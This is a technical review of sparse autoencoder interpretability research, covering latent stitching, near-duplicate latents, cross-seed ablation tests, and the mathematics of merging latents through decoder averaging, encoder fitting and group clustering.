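*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAE stitching, which moves latents from a wide dictionary into a narrow one trained on the same layer. The experiments used eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and two from Gemma Scope.

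The first experiment adds a single latent from the wide dictionary and leaves everything else alone. Let $r = h - \hat{h}$ be what the narrow dictionary fails to reconstruct on some token, and let $z\,d$ be the new latent's contribution. The squared error changes by

$$\|r - z\,d\|^2 - \|r\|^2 = z^2 - 2z\,(r \cdot d),$$

so the addition helps only if $r \cdot d$ is more than $z/2$. In other words, the narrow dictionary has to be missing more than half of what the new latent writes. If it already writes most of that, the new latent writes it a second time and the reconstruction overshoots.

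Leask and colleagues sort the wide dictionary's latents by their highest decoder cosine similarity with any latent in the narrow one. They call latents below 0.7 "novel" and those above it "reconstruction" latents. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, a forum post on the same work, give the counts for adding each latent of a 1,536-wide dictionary to a 768-wide one.

| Effect on reconstruction error | Novel latents (657) | Reconstruction latents (879) |
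|---|---|---|
| Error falls | 628 (96%) | 281 (32%) |
| Error rises | 29 (4%) | 598 (68%) |

A low cosine was a good sign that a latent carried new information. For example, one latent in the wide dictionary fired on "make sure", while its nearest neighbour in the narrow one, at a cosine of 0.35, fired on words like "suggest" and "note". A high cosine was a much less reliable sign that a latent was superfluous. Nearly a third of the reconstruction latents lowered the error, which means the narrow dictionary was missing more than half of what they wrote even though it had a latent with a similar direction. One likely reason is that the similar latent did not fire on the same tokens, or fired too weakly.

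The 0.7 threshold is also specific to these dictionaries. Bussmann and Leask chose it because most additions switched from helping to hurting around that value, and they call the choice somewhat arbitrary. Leask and colleagues used 0.4 for the Gemma Scope SAEs.

In the second experiment, Leask and colleagues link a narrow latent to a wide latent whenever their cosine exceeds the threshold, then replace the narrow latents in each connected group with the group's wide ones. Some wide latents were close to several narrow ones, which suggests that these wide latents are combinations. If "blue" and "square" have directions at right angles, a "blue square" latent halfway between them has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.707$ with each. This is just above the threshold, so "blue" and "square" end up in the same group even though their cosine with each other is 0. This does no harm in a swap, because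 the whole group is replaced together. But merging every connected group into a single latent would merge "blue" with "square". Requiring every pair in a group to exceed the threshold avoids this.

Bussmann and Leask report that most single swaps raised the error slightly while reducing the number of active latents. Leask and colleagues report that the swaps lowered the error on average. Both can be true if a few swaps lower the error a lot, or if a swap works better once others have been made. The totals show that the swaps help when made together. The 768-wide dictionary has an error of 2.72 and the 1,536-wide one 2.22. Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller one cuts its error by almost 10%, to about 2.45. If the swaps then complete the change to the wider dictionary, they must remove roughly another 0.2 in total. The latents of one dictionary have adapted to each other during training,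 so scoring replacements one at a time can be misleading about their combined effect.

Compression does the opposite, replacing several specific latents with fewer general ones. On average, the wide dictionary's groups used fewer active latents than the groups they replaced, so reversing the replacement would tend to make more latents fire per token. For example, a "blue" latent and a "square" latent would fire together in place of a single "blue square" latent.

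In the same set of SAEs, the one trained with 49,152 latents has an error of 1.210, about 6% higher than the 1.144 of the one with 98,304, with nearly the same number of latents active. Merging the widest dictionary down to half its size is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the error by less than that, unless the aim is to keep latents that someone has already labelled.

Bussmann and Leask also built something close to a dictionary without near-duplicates. They started with the 768 latents of the smallest SAE and went through the wider SAEs in order of size, adding only latents whose cosine similarity with every latent already included was below 0.7. After they retrained the decoder on 100 million tokens, the dictionary of 40,214 latents had a lower error than the ordinary SAE with 98,304.

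The new dictionaries use far more latents at once, which weakens the evidence that similar latents are dispensable. One with 10,485 latents had about 110 active per token, compared with 44 for an ordinary SAE of 12,288. Extra active latents reduce the error by themselves, so the comparison can't separate their effect from the effect of leaving out near-duplicates. Retraining also mattered, because without it the dictionaries got worse as latents from more SAEs accumulated. Many moderately similar directions added up and made the reconstruction overshoot.

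### Latents made of several parts

Leask and colleagues trained meta-SAEs to see what the wide dictionary's combinations consist of. A meta-SAE is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE, so it rewrites each latent's direction as a sum of a few simpler directions. It split a latent for "Einstein" into directions for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. Many of the basic directions resembled latents in narrower SAEs.

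Such combinations arise from the same sparsity pressure as absorption. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe every coloured shape, but two have to fire each time, whereas only one has to fire if each of the nine combinations has its own latent. A wide dictionary has room for all nine, even though they add no information to the original six.

Like latents split from the same feature, two combined latents look similar when they share most of their parts. For example, the latents for two famous German scientists might each be an equal mix of "scientist", "Germany", "famous person" and a part that identifies the individual. If all the parts are orthogonal, the cosine between the latents is 0.75. Averaging them keeps the three shared parts at full strength but halves each identifying part, leaving a latent for famous German scientists in general.

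Bussmann and Leask note in the comments under their post that the 768-wide SAE has one latent for weekdays, while the 49,152-wide SAE has latents for individual days. The weekday direction is close to the mean of the day directions, so merging the day latents by averaging their decoders would roughly restore the weekday latent and lose the difference between Monday and Tuesday.

Meta-SAEs suggest another way to shrink a dictionary, by replacing combined latents with their parts. This keeps the distinctions but makes more latents active on each token. Meta-SAEs don't test replacing one latent with a similar one.

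### Near-duplicates among the most dominant latents

Zhang and Wang looked for near-duplicates within single dictionaries, where a merge would happen. They evaluated more than 600 SAEs from seven families and ranked each SAE's latents by dominance, a latent's average share of the total activation on a token. Their main cut-off for redundancy was a decoder cosine of 0.7, and they repeated the analysis at cut-offs from 0.6 to 0.9.

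Near-duplicates were concentrated among the dominant latents. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates each as the average active latent (95% interval 1.51 to 1.74), and this ratio was above 1 in 71.5% of SAEs. The concentration varied widely between SAEs. In standard ReLU SAEs, an average of 20.5% of the 100 most dominant latents had a near-duplicate in the dominant quarter, and the top 100 contained an average of 296 near-duplicate pairs. Twenty or so latents can form only about 200 pairs, so a minority of SAEs must have large clusters of dominant latents that point in nearly the same direction.

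The members of these clusters are less alike than their decoders suggest, even though the clusters look like the best place to start merging. Among near-duplicates in the dominant quarter, the encoder rows had an average cosine of 0.43, compared with 0.66 for near-duplicates in the rest of the dictionary. So the pairs that carry the most activation also differ most in when they fire. Labels are also slightly less helpful for dominant latents. Given only a latent's description, a language model correctly ranked three passages by activation 61.8% of the time for dominant latents and 64.1% for the others.

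Zhang and Wang use the term "feature sharding" for latents that write nearly the same direction in different contexts. Their example is a pair of latents from a TopK SAE with about 65,000 latents on Pythia-160M. One fires on the definite article, and the other on possessives such as "whose". The pair has a decoder cosine of 0.74 and an encoder cosine of 0.21. In the sample, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times.

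To compare the two latents' effects, Zhang and Wang added each decoder direction, at equal strength, to the model's activations at positions where neither latent was active. They used 18 prompts from a fixed family and recorded the logit of one target word, "aim". The first direction raised the logit by 0.556 on average, with increases on 15 prompts, and the second raised it by 0.611, with increases on 16. The two sets of effects had a cosine similarity of 0.943, and they were clearly stronger than the effects of control latents with dissimilar decoders.

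Merging this pair would erase a distinction between contexts, as merging the two bracket latents would. The dictionary would no longer separate articles from possessives, but the model's predictions might barely change, as long as the new encoder row responded to both.

Even the claim about predictions needs some care. The two decoders are 42 degrees apart, so each has a component that the other lacks, and a test on one target word could easily miss that component's effect. Zhang and Wang also added the directions in contexts where the latents don't normally fire, which shows what the directions can do but not what the latents do when they fire normally.

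The pair is an illustration, so we can't infer from it how common sharding is. In a broader count, Zhang and Wang found that in 21.5% of pairs with aligned decoders, the two latents fired at largely separate positions. In another 15.3%, one latent fired mostly at positions where the other also fired, which fits absorption. The remaining 63% fitted neither description. There is some evidence that latents with similar directions often behave similarly. Bussmann and Leask found a high correlation between decoder cosine and a co-activation measure among similar latents, although they give no figure. Zhang and Wang found that latents with closer decoders also had more similar written explanations, with a rank correlation of 0.42.

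### Ablating a latent and its match from another training run

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) is the most careful test of whether similar latents do the same thing. Li used DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that turn an image into a list of vectors, one for each patch. Li did not test a language model, so the percentages may not carry over to text.

Li trained five SAEs from different random seeds on the same layer and paired their latents one to one so that the total decoder cosine was as high as possible. For each sampled latent, Li ablated it and recorded the change $\delta$ in the model's output, then restored it, ablated its match in another SAE and recorded the change $\delta'$. The pair passes if

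$$\frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2} \le 0.25,$$

with the sums taken over held-out images. A match that pushes the output in exactly the right direction at half the strength scores 0.25 and just passes. Unlike a causal similarity score, this measure also penalises a difference in the size of the effect.

Each of the three settings had 2,560 pairs. Li also counted strong matches, in which the decoder and encoder cosines were both above 0.7.

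| Setting | Pairs that pass | Strong matches | Share of strong matches that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6, 6,144 latents | 304 (12%) | 512 | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11, 6,144 latents | 1,057 (41%) | 1,338 | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, 3,072 latents | 1,790 (70%) | 2,016 | 89% |

Every pair that passed was a strong match, so two cosines of at least 0.7 were necessary in these settings but not sufficient. In the first setting, which had by far the densest SAEs (552 latents active on each patch), two in five strong matches failed.

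Li confirmed that the test measures what it should by running it on two kinds of altered copies of the SAEs. In one kind, Li reordered the latents and rescaled each encoder and decoder without changing any latent's contribution. All 640 pairs passed. In the other, Li kept every decoder direction but moved the encoder rows to different latents. Each latent then had a match with a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but none of the 640 pairs passed. Decoder cosine alone therefore can't establish that two latents are interchangeable. This agrees with the algebra of Suvorikova and colleagues, in which low co-activation limits causal similarity however close the decoders are.

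Several latents together might still replace a latent that has no good single match. Li tried two ways of doing this. The first added up to eight latents from the other SAE one by one, and the second fitted a weighted sum of all of them. Neither helped much. In the third setting, the number of passes rose from 1,790 to 1,795 with the first method and 1,852 with the second. Among latents with weak matches, the weighted sum let at most 11 more pass in any setting, out of 544 to 2,048. For most of the latents that failed, Li found no combination in the other dictionary that reproduced their effect, which suggests that they were not simply split into several latents there.

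Li also looked for cheap rules that predict the outcome without running the later layers. The better rule compares what the two latents write at the SAE's own layer. Let $c$ be their decoder cosine, $\rho$ their co-activation, and $r$ the overall size of the second latent's activations divided by that of the first. The squared difference between their contributions, relative to the first latent's contribution, is

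$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

For given $c$ and $\rho$, this is smallest at $r = c\rho$, where it equals $1 - (c\rho)^2$. It can fall to 0.25 only if $c\rho$ reaches about 0.87. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 therefore fails even if the two latents fire on the same tokens with exactly proportional activations. The article and possessive latents, which almost never fire together, would score close to 1, as if the second latent did nothing to replace the first.

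This rule was wrong on only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Li added it after seeing the main results, but it remained accurate on new images and on a second sample of latents. A simpler rule, fixed in advance, predicts a pass if the decoder cosine is at least 0.96 and the encoder cosine is at least 0.71. Across the three settings, it predicted 2,982 passes, of which only 20 were failures, and it missed 189 pairs that passed.

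Two latents that make similar contributions at the SAE's layer can still affect the output differently. Li found one pair whose contributions differed by only 0.178 at the layer but whose effects on the output differed by 0.451, and this discrepancy also appeared on a separate set of images.

### Directions that match latents that never fire

A latent can also have the right decoder direction but do nothing. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) studied this mainly in a toy model, where the true features are known. The model compresses 32 artificial features into 8 numbers and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained two TopK SAEs of 128 latents on it, a good one with 4 active latents and a deliberately poor one with 13. Each true feature was then matched to the latent with the closest decoder direction.

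For each match, Bal presented inputs containing only that feature, ablated the latent, and divided the drop in the feature's output by the average change in the other features' outputs. A high value of this "ablation specificity" means that the latent affects its own feature and little else. Across both SAEs, the correlation between cosine and the logarithm of specificity was 0.66, so cosine accounts for about 43% of the variation.

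Bal repeated the experiment with a stricter pipeline and calculated the correlation separately for each SAE, using only latents that fired. The correlation was 0.86 in the good SAE and 0.47 in the poor one, each calculated from about 20 pairs. Cosine similarity was therefore a weaker guide in the poor SAE, where checking the latents matters most.

In the first run, 17 of the poor SAE's 22 matched latents never fired when their feature was present. In the abstract, Bal counts all 17 as features with a cosine of at least 0.90, but only about a tenth of the features in that SAE reached 0.90. In the repeat, 18 of the 22 reached 0.90, and 3 of those 18 never fired when their feature was present. The repeat gives a more useful estimate of how often a latent in a poor SAE has a high cosine but never fires for its feature.

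The good SAE had two silent matches with cosines above 0.999 because the toy model stored some features in pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions. The SAE learned one latent for each pair, and that latent fired for only one of the two features because activations can't be negative. Bal's matching ignores the sign of the cosine, so the same latent also counted as a near-perfect match for the other feature. A merge search that keeps the sign would score that match near −1, so it would never become a merge candidate.

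Bal also used 83 concepts to test a published SAE for GPT-2 Small. Only seven concepts had a close match, and one of those matches never fired. These matches are too few to estimate a rate. The whole audit compares latents with features, not with each other, so it provides only indirect evidence about merging.

### Why match rates between training runs differ so widely

Cosine matches between seeds are a natural standard for what counts as "the same latent", but published match rates range from almost none of the dictionary to most of it. At the low end, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, trained TopK SAEs on Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and on copies of those models with some weights removed. Between 1.1% and 3.9% of latents had a counterpart in another seed's dictionary, meaning the two were each other's nearest neighbours with a cosine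 of at least 0.7. At the high end, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations.

The two figures measure different things. Song and colleagues pair all the latents one to one and average the absolute cosines, so 0.80 is a similarity, not a share of latents. This difference can't explain the whole gap, though. Since no cosine exceeds 1, an average of 0.80 requires at least a third of the pairs to be at 0.7 or above. Requiring mutual nearest neighbours is stricter than pairing one to one, but it is unlikely to reduce a third to 3%.

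Differences in training probably explain most of the rest. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that the average matched cosine between seeds rises with training time and falls as the dictionary gets wider or more latents are active. Its standard SAE was trained on 8 billion tokens. Borobia and colleagues used 1.5 million tokens and repeated each one roughly 30 to 50 times. Their SAEs left 36–41% of the variance unexplained on the intact models, which also suggests that the dictionaries had not converged.

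Borobia and colleagues also found that an SAE trained on the intact model and one trained on a lightly pruned copy matched on 50–80% of latents, far more than two SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds. They take this as evidence that the features survive pruning. But they used seed 0 as the reference for these comparisons, and if both SAEs started from that seed, many latents may match because training had not moved them far from the same starting directions. This would also explain why rare latents matched best, since a latent that seldom fires receives few updates. In Gemma 3 with 30% of the weights removed by magnitude, 76% of the rarest fifth of latents matched, compared with 15% of the most frequent fifth.

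The lowest rates therefore reflect short training runs more than SAEs in general. They still matter when compressing a briefly trained dictionary, because a second training run might produce quite different merge candidates.

How closely a latent matches another is also a poor guide to how much it matters. Borobia and colleagues found that ablating the 100 latents that matched best between the intact and pruned models changed the model's predictions about as much as ablating the 100 that matched worst. So the lack of a close counterpart does not show that a latent is safe to delete.

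### How far a high cosine can be trusted

For ordinary near-duplicates in a language-model SAE, a decoder cosine of 0.7 justifies only shortlisting a pair. At that level, a third of GPT-2's reconstruction latents still added information, and about a fifth of the aligned pairs in the atomic-unit study by Zhang and Wang fired mostly in different places. A cosine very close to 1 justifies using a single decoder direction for both latents, because little of what either one writes would be lost, but it does not justify using a single encoder row.

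The case for replacing one latent with another is much stronger if their encoder rows also agree. Fewer than 1% of the pairs that met Li's thresholds, 0.96 for the decoders and 0.71 for the encoders, were false matches. Anyone working on text would have to refit these thresholds, which would probably be less reliable within one dictionary. Latents from different seeds can easily be copies of the same feature because they don't compete during training. Within a TopK dictionary, latents do compete for places, and near-duplicates survive more easily if they fire on different tokens.

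Failing Li's test does not rule out a merge. The test checks whether one existing latent can replace another, but a merge creates a new latent, which can activate on the tokens of both if a single encoder row can separate those tokens from the rest.

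## Carrying out a merge and calculating what it removes

Merging latents takes five steps:

1. Form groups of latents that are similar enough to merge.
2. Choose one decoder direction for each group.
3. Build an encoder row and bias (plus a threshold for JumpReLU) that make the new latent fire where the old ones did.
4. Rescale the new latent so that its decoder direction has length one and its contributions have the right size.
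5. Optionally, refit the other latents around the new one.

The simplest group is a pair. Call its two latents the parents of the merged one.

### Choosing the merged direction

The plain mean adds the parents' decoder directions and divides by the length of the sum. The energy-weighted mean first multiplies each direction by its latent's energy, so a latent that fires often and strongly counts for more. A third choice, the leading principal component, is the unit vector $m$ that keeps as much energy as possible. If only one parent fires at a time, this is the $m$ that maximises

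$$\sum_i w_i\,(d_i\cdot m)^2, \qquad \text{where } w_i=\mathbb{E}[z_i^2] \text{ is the energy of latent } i.$$

When parents fire together, the calculation changes because the merged latent has to reproduce the sum of their contributions. Suvorikova and colleagues give the energy of that sum, which for two latents is $w_1 + w_2 + 2\,\mathbb{E}[z_1z_2]\,(d_1\cdot d_2)$. The last term is large for near-duplicates that often fire on the same token, so for these the principal component should come from the summed contributions.

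When the two parents have equal energy, all three choices give the same direction. They differ when one parent has much more energy than the other. Suppose the cosine is 0.9, the parents never fire together, and the first has nine times the energy of the second.

| Merged direction | Energy lost from the first parent | Energy lost from the second parent | Energy lost overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
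| Energy-weighted mean | 0.2% | 15.7% | 1.7% |
| Leading principal component | 0.2% | 15.9% | 1.7% |

Weighting by energy cuts the total loss by two thirds, but the weaker parent loses three times as much as with the plain mean. Energy weighting is better if only reconstruction matters, while the plain mean is safer for rare features.

Training a narrow SAE from scratch can produce the same kind of merge. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) studies models that represent images and text in one shared space. It proves that if a simplified SAE has fewer latents than feature directions, some directions must share a latent, and the best decoder column for each shared latent is the leading principal component. When the directions have equal energy, those closest in angle tend to share a latent, even if they represent different concepts. The proof assumes that features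 are extremely rare, that only one latent fires at a time, and that the encoder and decoder share weights, so it describes real SAEs only roughly.

### The energy that a merge loses

Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be unit vectors with cosine $c$, and let $m$ be their normalised mean. The sum $d_1+d_2$ has squared length $2+2c$, so

$$m = \frac{d_1+d_2}{\sqrt{2+2c}}, \qquad d_1\cdot m = \frac{1+c}{\sqrt{2+2c}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}.$$

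When the first parent fires alone with strength $z$, it writes $z\,d_1$. The closest that the merged latent can get is the part of this along $m$, which is $z\,(d_1\cdot m)\,m = z\,(d_1+d_2)/2$. The missing part is

$$z\,d_1 - z\,\frac{d_1+d_2}{2} = z\,\frac{d_1-d_2}{2}, \qquad \text{with squared length } z^2\,\frac{2-2c}{4} = z^2\,\frac{1-c}{2}.$$

So when the first parent latent fires alone, the merge loses a fraction $(1-c)/2$ of the energy. The lost part lies entirely along $d_1-d_2$, the direction that distinguishes the two parents. When the second parent fires alone, the lost part has the same size and the opposite sign.

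Lee and colleagues derive the same expression by analysing two published training methods. Both methods add a term to the loss to make matching image and text features share a latent. When the weight on this term exceeds a threshold, the best SAE replaces the two directions with their normalised mean and loses $(1-c)/2$ of the energy.

If both parents fire on a token, with strengths $z_1$ and $z_2$, the missing part is $(z_1-z_2)(d_1-d_2)/2$. The average loss over a text is therefore

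$$\frac{1-c}{2}\,\bigl(w_1 + w_2 - 2\rho\sqrt{w_1w_2}\bigr),$$

where $\rho$ is the co-activation of the two latents. It falls to zero if they always fire together at equal strength. It is also zero if $c=1$, so merging the latents of an ideal split, which all share one decoder direction, restores the general latent exactly.

### What the lost energy can do to a prediction

A small loss of energy can still change a prediction a lot. Suppose two tokens share all the probability, and the later layers make the difference between their logits equal to 10 times the activation's component along the lost direction.

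With $c=0.9$ and an activation of 1, the first parent's component along the lost direction is $\sqrt{0.05}\approx 0.224$. The logit difference is 2.24, so the first token has probability $1/(1+e^{-2.24})\approx 0.90$. For the second parent, the difference is −2.24 and the probability is 0.10. The merged latent has no component along this direction, so the first token's probability is 0.50 whichever parent would have fired.

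The KL divergence from the original prediction to the new one is

$$0.9034\,\ln\frac{0.9034}{0.5} + 0.0966\,\ln\frac{0.0966}{0.5} \approx 0.38 \text{ nats}.$$

If the original probabilities were well calibrated, the next-token loss also rises by an average of 0.38 nats each time one of the parents would have fired, even though the merge loses only 5% of the energy. The table repeats the calculation for other cosines.

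| Decoder cosine | Energy lost | First token's probability before the merge | Cost per firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 0.67 or 0.33 | 0.06 nats |
| 0.9 | 5% | 0.90 or 0.10 | 0.38 nats |
| 0.7 | 15% | 0.98 or 0.02 | 0.59 nats |

The merge can't raise the loss by more than $\ln 2\approx 0.69$ nats here, because the correct token still has a probability of one half afterwards. With a gain of 1 instead of 10, the merge at cosine 0.9 would raise the loss by only 0.006 nats. The cosine determines how much energy the merge removes, but the effect on predictions depends on the gain, which is a property of the language model's later layers and can't be determined from the dictionary.

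### Building the encoder

The calculation so far assumes that the merged latent fires at the right times and at the best possible strength. The decoder directions are little help with this. Zhang and Wang describe encoder rows as gates, which must lie nearly at right angles to typical activations so that the latents stay off most of the time, a constraint that decoder directions don't have.

Averaging the parents' encoder rows is easy, but the merged latent can miss inputs that activated a parent. Suppose both rows have length one, their cosine is 0.43 (the average that Zhang and Wang found for dominant near-duplicates), and both biases are −0.8. An input equal to the first row gives the first parent an activation of $1-0.8=0.2$. With the same bias, the averaged row gives $(1+0.43)/2-0.8=-0.085$, so the merged latent stays off. Raising its bias to −0.515 would restore the activation of 0.2,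 but the merged latent would then also fire on an input whose dot product with each row is 0.6, which activates neither parent.

No choice of row and bias removes this problem completely. A ReLU latent fires on every input on one side of a flat boundary. Unless the parents' rows are parallel, no single flat boundary puts all the inputs that activate either parent on the same side. A merge can work only because real activations fill a small part of the space.

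A better method is to fit the new row to data. A researcher runs text through the original SAE and calculates, for each token, the component of the parents' joint contribution along $m$, which is the activation the merged latent should have. Ordinary optimisation then finds the row and bias that best reproduce these activations. In GPT-2 Small, this means fitting 769 numbers for each merged latent. The sample needs enough tokens on which each parent fires, or the new row will match the more common parent and miss the other. It also needs tokens that almost activated a parent.

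Rescaling keeps the contribution the same when the decoder direction changes length. Half the sum of the parents' directions, $(d_1+d_2)/2$, has length $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$, about 0.975 at cosine 0.9. Stretching it to length one requires multiplying the activation by 0.975. In a ReLU SAE, this means multiplying the encoder row and bias by the same factor. A JumpReLU SAE needs the same change to its threshold. (A row that the researcher has fitted to the component along $m$ already includes the factor.)

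With TopK, even this rescaling can have side effects, because only the latents with the $k$ largest values fire. Suppose $k$ is 3 and the four highest values on a token are 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.75, with the first belonging to a parent. If the averaged row gives the merged latent only 0.715, it drops to fourth place and the latent at 0.75 fires instead. Bal suggests that some latents with well-placed decoders also never fire because their values don't rank in the top $k$.

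On tokens where both parents used to fire, the merge instead frees one of the $k$ places for a latent outside the merge. This usually improves the reconstruction, but that latent now fires on new tokens, so its old label may no longer fit. BatchTopK SAEs avoid both effects because their threshold is fixed after training.

The last step, refitting, lets the other latents compensate for the merge. The method that needs less compute holds all activations fixed and solves a least-squares problem for the decoder columns. Further training also adjusts the encoder. Both methods reduce the average error, so they favour high-energy latents over rare ones, and they can alter latents already labelled. Measuring the damage before and after refitting shows how much the other latents compensate.

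### Larger groups and chaining

If $n$ latents have decoder directions that all have cosine $c$ with each other, replacing those directions with their plain mean loses a fraction $(n-1)(1-c)/n$ of each latent's energy when it fires alone. At $c=0.9$, the loss is 5% for a pair and 9% for ten latents, and it stays below 10% for a group of any size.

Groups from a similarity search may be much looser than that. The simplest method links every pair above a cut-off and treats each connected component as a group, meaning all the latents that a chain of links can reach. A cosine of 0.9 is an angle of 25.8 degrees. If the links all turn the same way in one plane, the angles add up:

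| Links in the chain | Angle between the ends | Cosine between the ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.8° | 0.90 |
| 2 | 51.7° | 0.62 |
| 3 | 77.5° | 0.22 |

Chaining joins dissimilar latents through a series of similar pairs. For example, three links join four latents. Even if every link passes a strict test, with a cosine of 0.9, merging the four latents into their normalised mean can lose 39% of the energy of each latent at the ends. This worst case occurs when the chain keeps turning the same way in a single plane. If each link instead turns at right angles to the previous ones, the cosine between the two end latents is $0.9^3\approx 0.73$.

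A merge procedure that joined each latent to its nearest neighbour could also build long chains. *C²R* (2026) uses the nearest neighbour by decoder cosine to detect redundant latents during SAE training, and penalises closer neighbours more strongly. Chaining does no harm there because the method doesn't merge latents.

Complete linkage, the rule that every pair in a group must be above the cut-off, prevents chaining and limits the average loss. If the latents have equal energy and fire one at a time, the average loss in a group of $n$ latents is at most $(n-1)(1-c)/n$, where $c$ is here the cut-off. A cut-off of 0.9 keeps the average below 10% in a group of any size, though a single member can lose more. However, the groups depend on the order in which latents are joined. In a chain of three latents, the middle one can pair with either neighbour, leaving the other neighbour unmerged.

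Ward linkage is a compromise that joins, at each step, the two clusters whose merger adds least to the variance within clusters. *ConceptViz* (2025), a visual tool for exploring SAE features, uses Ward linkage to group features into 10, 30 or 90 clusters, partly because it avoids chaining. These clusters suit browsing, but with thousands of features in at most 90 clusters, many members will be far too different to merge.

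Subspace clustering groups latents whose decoder directions lie in the same low-dimensional space, such as a plane. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) applies it to a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents, trained on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The algorithm works like k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, except that each centre is a subspace. Two latents in the same cluster can have decoder directions at right angles to each other, so they aren't necessarily duplicates.

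Levinson chose 13 clusters of 4 to 26 latents whose joint activity seemed to form a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions). One cluster, of six latents, appeared to represent grammatical person, with corners for the first, second and third person. For each cluster, Levinson tested whether a token's position in the simplex predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single latent did. It did for 5 of the 13 clusters, either near the corners or in the interior, and for none of three randomly composed clusters in the reported figures. In those five, a merge that kept only one latent's activation would lose information about the model's predictions.

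The other eight clusters may not be safe to merge. Levinson explains that their latents may tile a shared variable, each covering its own region. In the test, a different latent could be the best predictor for each next token, so a cluster could fail even if all its latents were needed.

### When a group spans several dimensions

Some features are inherently multidimensional. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) shows that Mistral-7B, an open language model, represents the months as a ring in calendar order. An ordinary SAE covers such a ring with many latents.

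Representing a circular feature takes many latents if only one can fire at a time. Keeping the error within 10% of the radius requires 16 lines through the centre, and each line needs two opposite latents because activations can't be negative, which makes 32. Neighbouring latents are then 11.25 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.98, so a search for connected components would link all 32 into one group even with a cut-off of 0.95. Their mean is the zero vector, so averaging them gives no merged direction. If two latents can fire together, four are enough. Dalili and Mahdavi prove more generally that the number of directions needed grows rapidly as the allowed error shrinks, unless as many latents can fire together as the feature has dimensions.

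*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a messier pattern in real models, where a moderate number of latents cover overlapping regions of a curved shape. For temperature, one latent fires at the cold end and another at the hot end. Goodfire finds these groups by clustering latents by statistical dependencies in when they fire, so the method doesn't rely on the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors.

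Dalili and Mahdavi also measured how many dimensions clusters of similar latents span. They clustered the decoder directions of two published SAEs and, for each cluster of more than three latents, counted the principal components needed to capture 80% of the variance. The median ratio of latents to principal components was 2.18 for GPT-2 and 1.67 for Mistral-7B. At those ratios, a cluster of ten latents would need about five dimensions in GPT-2 and six in Mistral-7B. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the GPT-2 clusters came from spectral clustering and the Mistral clusters were connected components at a cosine similarity of 0.5 or more.

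These ratios show that the differences within a typical cluster don't lie along a single line, but they don't measure the loss from a merge. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the mean first, so the number of components depends on how many dimensions the directions differ in, not on how large the differences are. Ten directions that all have cosine 0.9 with each other can need eight components, a ratio of 1.25, although merging them loses only 9% of the energy.

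One alternative to merging is to keep the group as a subspace. Dalili and Mahdavi's subspace-aware SAE (SASA) does this from the start of training. It replaces single latents with groups, each with several encoder rows and decoder columns. For every token, it calculates the length of each group's vector of encoder values, keeps the groups with the longest vectors, and sets the rest to zero. Within an active group, the coordinates can vary freely, so one group can represent a whole ring. A penalty shrinks the dimensions a group doesn't need.

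An experiment on GPT-2 compared 4,096 groups of six columns with ordinary SAEs that had the same total of 24,576 columns. It then used at most six columns to try to identify which member of a family was present, such as which weekday.

| | SASA | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct family member identified | 86.2% | 68.9% (best) |
| Loss recovered | 98.7% | 99.6–99.7% |
| Score for written explanations | 83.2% | 86.3–88.4% |

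SASA uses far fewer units and keeps the distinctions within a family, but its shortfall in recovered loss is three to four times as large. It leaves fewer units to label, but the dictionary is no smaller because the number of decoder columns is the same.

A researcher with a finished dictionary could save some memory in a similar way by sharing only the decoder. For example, if the directions of ten GPT-2 latents fit well enough into five dimensions, five shared columns and a small table of coefficients can replace the ten decoder columns. This saves about a quarter of the group's weights, and because all ten encoder rows stay, every latent fires as before. In the smallest case, two latents with nearly the same direction share one decoder column and keep their own encoder rows. This would suit the two bracket latents, one for code and one for prose.

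### Grouping under a shared label

A merge can't be reversed without the original vectors, because infinitely many pairs of directions have the same mean. If the aim is just to have fewer things to read, similar latents can share a label instead of being merged.

Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, use labels in this way to find the themes in a collection of documents or images. They leave the SAE unchanged and learn which words go with each latent. They then use k-means to sort the latents into any chosen number of topics. Each topic's word probabilities are a weighted average over its latents:

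$$P(\text{word}\mid\text{topic}) = \frac{\sum_{i\in\text{topic}} P(\text{word}\mid i)\,P(i)}{\sum_{i\in\text{topic}} P(i)},$$

where $P(i)$ is latent $i$'s average share of the activation. Suppose one latent has a share of 0.03 and gives "apple" a probability of 0.20, while another has a share of 0.01 and gives it 0.04. The merged topic gives "apple" $(0.0060+0.0004)/0.04=0.16$.

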